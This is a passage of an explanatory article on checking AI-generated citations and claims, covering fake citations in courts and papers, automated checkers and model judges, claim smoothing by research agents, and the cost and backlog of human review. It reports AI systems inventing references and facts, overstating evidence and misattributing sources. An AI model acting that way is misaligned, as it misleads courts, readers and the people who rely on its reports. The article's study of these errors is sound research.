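The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The fall may turn out to be smaller if more cases from recent months come to light.

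People can also use a model's answer without meaning to use AI. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### Rules and penalties

Some courts now explicitly require the lookup. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules: anyone filing a document must verify that the legal authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. This makes it harder for a lawyer to blame the software, but the court still has to notice a false verification.

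Authors face a one-year ban from arXiv if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. 404 Media reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave invented references and a leftover model comment offering to make changes as examples of such evidence. According to daily.dev's summary of the policy, moderators flag a paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

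The high standard of evidence makes sense given how often real references fail to match. But it means somebody has to examine each suspicious reference by hand, and arXiv has little spare time for this. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. At about 30 references per paper, the average in Zhao and colleagues' data, that is 1.2 million references. If software failed to match 1.54% of them, Zhao and colleagues' rate before they searched Google Scholar, moderators would have nearly 19,000 to examine, which would take more than 600 hours a month at two minutes each. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts about whether arXiv can enforce the ban.

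By February 2026, publishers had not corrected or otherwise responded to more than 98% of the papers with fake references in the Lancet audit. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract every such paper. Topaz wants them to retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fake references, and points out that 91% of the papers had only one or two fake references.

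### Why people skip a check that takes seconds

GhostCite, a 2026 study that Rao and colleagues summarise, found that 87% of surveyed researchers claimed to always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% said they copied reference entries without checking them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers. Among reviewers, 77% didn't check references thoroughly, so authors usually can't rely on peer review to catch a fake.

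Looking up one citation takes seconds, but checking a whole list takes longer. CourtListener's web form checks one citation at a time, and its version for checking a full brief is meant for developers. Each reference that fails to match then takes a few minutes of searching, which often shows that a name was only misspelt.

Checking also seldom seems worthwhile to the person doing it. If 1% of a model's references are invented, someone who checks all 30 references in each paper will find nothing wrong in about three papers out of four. Skipping the check saves that person time immediately, while much of the harm from an invented reference falls on readers, opposing lawyers and judges.

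Warnings don't always stop lawyers from filing fake citations. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer filed 23 of them, many after learning of the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations in the papers were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty for the invented material.

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run the lookup automatically when an author submits a paper, before peer review begins. The author would then have to explain any reference that failed to match, and can usually do so faster than anyone else.

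## Checking whether a source supports the claim

Once a lookup finds the article cited in the speed-limit briefing, a person or a model judge has to compare the claim with the article's text.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the briefing cites the article for this statement about the neighbouring city: "It lowered its limit in 2019, and injuries then fell by 23%, mostly among children."

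The checker first splits the sentence into claims that can be right or wrong separately. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by changing "it" to "the neighbouring city" and "its limit" to "its speed limit". Without this step, the checker might accept a passage about a different city. Next, it fetches the article, finds the passages most relevant to each claim, and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.

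Suppose the article says only that the 20 mph limit took effect in May 2019 and that police recorded 200 injuries in the year before and 154 in the year after.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbouring city lowered its speed limit in 2019 | Supported | The article states it |
| Injuries in the neighbouring city fell by 23% after the change | Supported | The two counts imply it |
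| Most of the fall was among children | Not addressed | The article gives no ages |

If the article said that most of the fall was among adults, it would contradict the third claim. It matters to the official whether the article contradicts a claim or doesn't address it, because a claim it doesn't address may still be true and only need another source. Many studies count both kinds of claim as unsupported.

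Studies also differ in what they count. If two of a sentence's three claims have support, a method that counts each claim separately scores the sentence 67%. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project on checking long AI-written research reports, judges whole sentences and fails a sentence if any part of it fails, so the same sentence would score zero. The team chose this rule partly because software often splits sentences into claims badly.

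Splitting a sentence badly can lose the connection between its claims. "Injuries fell because the city lowered its limit" might become "the city lowered its limit" and "injuries fell". The article supports both claims but not the "because". Software can also split sentences too finely. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic checkers' claims with reference lists and found that most older checkers matched much less well on a second, human-annotated dataset. The older checkers seemed to produce many tiny or repeated claims. Repetition can distort a score, since a date stated in five ways counts as five claims that easily pass.

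A citation may also cover several sentences. A report might cite a source for a new solar cell's higher efficiency, then explain the improvement in the next sentence without a citation. A checker that looks only for citation markers would skip the explanation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, uses a model to trace such a sentence back to the earlier ones it depends on and check it against the sources those sentences cite.

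### Support and truth

A source can support a false claim. If the neighbouring city's police changed how they record injuries in 2019, the article's counts could support the 23% figure even though injuries actually fell by much less. A true claim can also have the wrong citation.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI legal research tools, separates these problems. It would call an answer misgrounded if the answer correctly said that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Lexis+ AI showed the opposite problem when it gave an outdated legal standard and cited a real case that no court had overturned. That case described an older ruling, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker that compared the answer only with the cited case could easily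 have accepted it.

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in 2024. Each tool searches a legal database and gives the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Vendors had promoted this as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Their rates therefore combine both kinds of error. The rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

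The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, so more than two in five of its remaining answers contained hallucinations.

These rates are out of date because the vendors have since released newer products, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. Both vendors disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its own tests had shown a lower rate. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that, in a later benchmark, legal and general AI tools answered research questions at least as accurately as lawyers.

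Filings that misrepresent their sources still reach courts. In April 2026, a US appeals court criticised a lawyer whose brief, prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A lookup that only confirmed the authorities existed wouldn't have caught these errors.

### How far to trust a model judge

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that checks whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. It put 800 medical questions to seven models, split the answers into statements, and used a language model to compare 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search,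 about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the distribution of its errors is still useful to know. Its unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers, since about half of its answers were fully supported. If the same share of unsupported statements had been spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time.

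Some of the errors were subtle. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by some of the researchers about an earlier version of the study, describes an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, but the cited source discussed only another type. According to a second answer, the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but its source concluded the opposite.

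In that earlier version, the model judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. A consensus contains fewer chance mistakes than one doctor's verdicts, so this result doesn't show that the judge was better than a doctor. Suppose three doctors are each right 93% of the time and their errors are independent. Two of them agree 87% of the time, and the majority of the three is right nearly 99% of the time. A judge that is right only 90% of the time would agree with that majority about 89% of the time, which is more often than the doctors agree with each other, even though the judge makes more mistakes than any of them.

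Overall agreement, like overall accuracy, can hide a high false accept rate. Suppose doctors find support for 70 of 100 statements, and the judge agrees with them on 89. If the other 11 are all unsupported statements that the judge accepted, it accepted 11 of the 30 unsupported statements, a false accept rate of 37%.

High agreement is good evidence that a model judge can estimate how often a system's citations fail across thousands of statements, but weaker evidence that an official should trust the judge's verdict on one sentence.

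### Working links, unsupported facts

Research agents are models that run many searches and write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations of 14 models. The study checked whether each link worked, then used model judges to decide whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts it was cited for.

For the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of factual checks passed. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its citations led to relevant pages, but 47.7% of its factual checks passed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate on factual checks, at 76.8%.

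The pass rate also fell when the researchers let two of the models make more tool calls, mostly to search for and read pages.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: factual checks passed | Claude Opus 4.6: factual checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which source as they collect more material. This is plausible, but their scoring may account for part of the fall. They tested each sentence against each of its citations separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both can fail twice even though the pages together fully support it. Agents that search more probably write more sentences like this. SourceCheckup was more lenient, at least in its earlier version, where a statement passed if any source in the answer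 supported it.

The judge may also have missed support that was on the page. The paper says the judge of relevance saw only 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. It doesn't say whether the judge of facts had the same limit, though its outline of the method gives both judges the same page text. If the limit applied to the judge of facts, a claim whose support came late in a long page would have failed, because that judge scored absent or uncertain facts as zero. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the factual verdicts by hand, but this would have exposed the problem only if they read the full pages.

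The pass rates are therefore uncertain, and the true share of supported facts could be much higher. But a short extract alone would not easily explain why the rate fell so far with more searching, unless the agents also began citing longer pages. The gap between working links and supported facts is probably too large to come from the scoring alone.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

A claim can have some support and still overstate the evidence. If the cited article found fewer injuries on residential streets in one city, the claim "20 mph limits reduce injuries" is too broad. A judge that must choose between "supported" and "unsupported" may well accept it.

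Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. To measure it, they run two agents over all the documents a report cites. One agent looks for evidence supporting each of the report's main conclusions, and the other looks for limits, exceptions and contrary findings. A model judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

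On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some conclusions left out the conditions under which a result held. Others combined findings that nobody had tested together, or used words like "definitively proves".

Two human annotators scored 73 conclusions with the same instructions as the judge, and one agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If that rate held for Claude Opus 5.5, the annotator would confirm smoothing in about 32% of its conclusions, not counting any that the judge missed. The two annotators gave a conclusion the same score only 58% of the time, so the line between a fair summary and an overstatement is unclear.

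GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, the agents relied on short extracts in the search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving them only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

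### Where the error enters

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each agent can distort a fact or drop its citation.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems. A model judge starts with the agent that wrote the final sentence and compares the sentence with the material that agent received. If the material doesn't support the sentence, the agent invented something. If it does, the judge checks whether the agent relied on uncited notes or left out citations. If the agent made no mistake, the trace moves back to the agent that supplied the material.

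In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were fabrications, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, the system with the smallest model, all the errors began with the orchestrator, and 95% were fabrications.

The method tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator because the trace stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher made up a figure and the orchestrator then dropped a citation, the method records only the orchestrator's mistake. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time had much lower error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9% across the three systems.

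In AI-Q, giving the orchestrator extracts from single documents instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of sentences with full citation support from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gains are uncertain. The judge that rated the sentences is also fallible, and matched the final human label on 38 of 50 test sentences.

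### Claims without a citation

If a claim has no citation, the checker has to find evidence. Google's SAFE, published in 2024, popularized this approach. It splits an answer into facts, writes web searches for each one and uses the results to judge it. According to Zheng and colleagues, checking one fact can take 13 steps: two model calls to make the fact understandable on its own and decide whether it is relevant, five to write searches, five searches and one verdict.

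Zheng and colleagues built EAVer to avoid most of that work. It groups claims about the same person, place or event, runs searches only for groups containing a claim it rates as uncertain, and keeps short notes so that one search can be used for several claims. It averaged about three searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE. On the human-annotated dataset, SAFE accepted 65.6% of unsupported claims and EAVer accepted 35.9%.

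EAVer also runs fewer searches by relying on its own memory, so it is only partly an outside check. On another dataset, it judged 85% of claims correctly when its confidence was high, 67% when it was moderate and 80% when it was lowest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that moderately familiar claims lead to vague searches. For example, a search on the claim "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

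SAFE makes the opposite mistake on specialist research, where it accepted only 41% of supported claims in Huang and colleagues' test. The evidence was often spread through a paper, but SAFE used only short extracts from search results. Its overall accuracy was 55.9%. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. With the same underlying model, it reached 83.4% accuracy and accepted 88% of supported claims. Its other scores suggest that it still accepted between a fifth and a quarter of unsupported claims.

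Searching more widely can reveal that a cited source is outdated or disputed, but web pages that agree may have copied the same source. Five news sites might repeat the 23% figure from one council press release, and a checker that counts pages would treat them as five confirmations instead of one. If the transport office publishes its briefing, a later search may even find it and use it as evidence for its own claims.

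### Answer keys, time and cost

Huang and colleagues also had PhD-level specialists judge claims from reports in their own fields. Some test claims were hidden among them, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. About four in five of the test claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every test claim would have scored about 80%. After three further rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, the specialists reached 90.9%. The evidence probably helped, but seeing the same claims again may have helped too.

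Faulty answer keys are a problem here too. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the official labels. When the researchers examined the disagreements, they attributed many to ambiguous claims or labels that didn't fit the evidence, and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. That estimate may be too high, because they examined only the disagreements.

The cost of a verdict depends mostly on how much the checker reads.

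| Checker | Cost per claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU's image-and-text checker | $0.013 | Model use only |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | $0.21 | 76.3% accuracy on research claims |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $1.16 | 83.4% accuracy on research claims |
| Hirsch and colleagues' graduate annotators | About $5.80 | Ten minutes at $35 an hour, for one annotator |

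The first figure comes from *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims that come with pictures. These tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so we can't tell from the table which checker is the best value. Checking a report with 200 claims using DeepFact-Eval would cost about $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten.

Specialists take even longer. Building the *DeepFact* benchmark took experts more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including repeat reviews. People can check simple claims much faster. In CSIRO's experiment with articles about threatened animals, participants needed less than a minute for each correct verdict.

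Searches can cost more than running the model. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures the work of checking AI-written misinformation, prices a web search at 2.5 cents and finds that searches make up about two thirds of the cost of checking an article. At that price, SAFE's searches would cost about $2.67 per answer and EAVer's about 8 cents. The cheapest models in *VEX-Bench* wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, while checking it cost more than 20 cents.

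## How much checking is worth its time and cost

Checking an AI answer can take more time or money than producing it, so an office that uses a model has to decide how much checking to do. Skipping the check saves time at first, but someone may later have to deal with the errors that got through.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Judged on time alone, the second analyst does better by 28 minutes, but that analyst's brief still contains the two wrong figures.

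### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo proposes measuring time saved together with extra escaped errors. Researchers would have people do the same kind of task with and without AI, and an auditor who didn't know which was which would look for errors in the finished work. The two results give a price at which the decision changes:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

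Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks the office saves 1,800 minutes, so it gains time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with. A wrong figure in an internal note might take five minutes to correct. If the council set its speed limits using the wrong figure and had to repeat a public consultation, dealing with the error would take far more than ten hours.

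Few studies report both how long people took and how often they were right. Lijo could calculate the break-even point for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. The break-even point was about 49 minutes, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if each additional wrong answer wasted less than that. A third group, who also got an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes and were right only 60.0% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but measuring only time would have missed the drop in accuracy in both groups that used it.

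### How long to keep checking

Lijo also has a mathematical model of how long a person should check each draft. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error, and *k* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

If *k* is 5, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, with each extra minute turning up fewer errors than the one before.

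A found error costs *R* minutes to repair, and an escaped one costs *c* minutes later, so finding an error saves *c* − *R*. During the first minute, the chance of finding an error is about *q*/*k*, so that minute saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. It is worth spending only if it saves more than one minute, which means that

*q* > *k* / (*c* − *R*)

With *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Checking is worthwhile only if more than that share of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is then *k* × ln(*q* / threshold), where *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error before checking. By that time, the share with an undiscovered error has fallen to the threshold, so another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile.

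| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4.2% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that, above the threshold, a better model saves time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished drafts, because people cut back on checking enough to offset the improvement. When the model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, they save 11.5 minutes per draft but leave as many errors as before.

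Making errors easier to find improves the finished work. If drafts linked each figure to its source and *k* fell to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would halve to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

This depends on people adjusting their checking to the error rate. An office that spent ten minutes checking every draft would miss 13.5% of errors. If the model's error rate fell from 20% of drafts to 2%, the share of drafts with a missed error would fall from 2.7% to 0.27%, but checking would take just as long. By Lijo's formula, the office would be spending too long checking the better model's drafts.

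The mathematical model also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that the checker never raises a false alarm. Lijo tested other assumptions. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the share of escaped errors changes as the AI model improves. If the checker stops at the first error found, 0.60% of drafts still contain an error when the AI model's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% do when it is 2%, so the better AI model leads to slightly worse finished work. The exactly constant result in the table therefore depends on the assumptions. More plausibly, people use some of the benefit of a better AI model to check less.

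### The cost of trusting a model too much

Suppose a checker believes that 2% of drafts contain an error when the true figure is 20%. The checker spends 4.3 minutes on each draft instead of 15.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors add about 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5. Believing the figure is 20% when it is 2% loses only 7 minutes per draft. An office that is unsure of a model's error rate should therefore assume that it is higher than it appears.

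An office can find out a model's error rate by auditing its drafts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, the office needs about 352 audits in a row without an error. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.85% would produce such a run only 5% of the time. Even a model that made an error in one draft in 1,000 would fail this test 30% of the time.

The result holds only for the kind of task the office audited, and only if the auditors catch every error. At 20 minutes each, 352 audits would take 117 hours, although the office would have checked many of those drafts anyway. If an escaped error took up 100 hours instead of ten, the office would need about 3,600 audits.

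### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the theory on a model judge. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the only errors were ones Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

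The reviewer did check more when Lijo told it that the error rate was higher, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% or more, it checked every line each time and missed no errors. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that a better model speeds up work without reducing the errors left in it. At rates of 10% or more, a better model would have done neither. The theory fits open-ended searches better than a list of nine figures, which a checker can finish.

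The evidence on misplaced trust is stronger. When 30% of the briefs had an error but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no brief did. By the values set in its instructions, trusting the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer fixed the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole loss came from not looking. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

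This study had one author, tested one reviewer model and no human subjects, and was large enough to detect only big effects. The model's instructions also specified the costs it should follow, which few human reviewers have in writing. People may check too little for other reasons, as the physicians who sent faulty AI drafts to patients did.

### How review shrank a hundredfold speed-up

In 2025, OpenAI announced that leading models could do professional tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. The claim came from a benchmark of work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper on that benchmark, also calculates how the time and cost change when an expert reviews every output.

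On the 220 tasks they used, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than the expert, but reviewers preferred its work to the human expert's only 39% of the time. In the simplest workflow, the expert reviews one attempt and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

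That is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the average time is (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 = 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
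| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is the fastest model if review time is excluded and the slowest if it is included. Using it would have taken the experts longer than doing the work themselves, because they would have rejected most of what they reviewed. With these times, a model saves time only if the expert accepts more than about 28% of its attempts. That threshold is the review time plus the model's time, divided by the 404 minutes an expert takes to do the task alone.

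Several of the paper's assumptions make AI look worse than it is. A model's work can be usable even if the expert's is better. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only those, the speed-up with one attempt would be about 2.2. The 109-minute review time may also be too long, because the reviewers were comparing several versions of the work. The calculation also leaves out the time many offices would spend reviewing the human's work.

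Other assumptions make AI look better. The calculation treats review as perfect and leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Nobody can work out the break-even cost without counting the errors that reviewers miss.

The paper gives speed figures only for models up to GPT-5, but its formula can be used to estimate how much a better model could add. A model as fast as GPT-5 whose work experts accepted 80% of the time would give a speed-up of 2.1 with one attempt and 2.8 with repeated attempts. Lijo points out that even an instant, perfect model couldn't exceed a speed-up of 404/109, or about 3.7, as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output. Any further speed-up would have to come from faster or less review.

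### When answers arrive faster than people can check them

These calculations assume that a reviewer is free when an answer arrives. If the transport office produces 50 briefings a day and its engineers can review 40, the backlog grows by ten a day, and after 20 working days a new briefing waits five days.

Waits get long even before that point. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times,

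average time from arrival to verdict = average review time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

If a review takes 20 minutes on average and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a verdict takes 100 minutes, including the wait for the reviewer. At 95% it takes 400 minutes, nearly a full working day.

A backlog also changes how much checking is worth doing on each answer. Lijo's threshold of 0.85% assumes that a minute of checking uses up only that minute. If the same minute could save five minutes when spent on another answer in the queue, the threshold rises fivefold, to 4.2%. It can then make sense to check each answer less, but more errors will go undetected.

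*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, at 46%, and its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

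The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed tripled, and so did the total number of pull requests, so the number that went unreviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or closure, even though they didn't go through more rounds of changes.

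The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have been right to check less, if the AI-written code was good enough, or it may have trusted AI too much. We can't tell which from the data in He et al., because nobody audited the finished code for errors. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI and set no limits on AI spending, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output.

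*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. But people reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI doesn't account for the whole gap.

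Some developers use AI to decide which code to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of surveyed developers said they used it to choose which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests. This can help reviewers use limited time well, but they may never see a mistake in a part that the AI ranks as safe.

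### Bug reports

Many software projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay for the reports through bug bounty programmes. AI has made these reports much easier to write. In September 2025, curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, was getting three or four reports a week. Its lead developer wrote that assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

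Many of the vulnerability reports sent to curl described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. According to Daniel Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. The false reports declined, but a larger number of good ones replaced them. In one especially busy week in late October, about ten arrived each day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would keep nearly four people busy full-time.

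Better bug reports gave maintainers more work in one respect. A maintainer can often dismiss an invented flaw quickly, but a real bug takes longer to understand, and someone then has to decide whether it is also a security risk. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl can't refuse AI-assisted reports, because most are now accurate and ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed.

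Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to file low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Curl also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. But it accepts some large batches by choice. After signing up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of them low severity. Each report came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested fix, which should make checking faster.

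Google's problem was closer to curl's earlier one. In October 2026, it temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme after invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had already warned in March about a surge of reports describing invented or minor bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause protects the reviewers' time but also turns away correct reports.

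### Conference papers

Academic conferences face the same imbalance. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

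STOC responded with rules that it calls experiments. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. STOC posts papers publicly with their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work.

Requiring authors to submit a video talk moves some of the work of checking onto them. An author who doesn't understand the paper will struggle to explain it, and a reviewer may notice within minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the videos, but allow them to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The video tests whether the authors understand the paper, not whether its proofs are right, and a nervous speaker with a correct proof could do badly.

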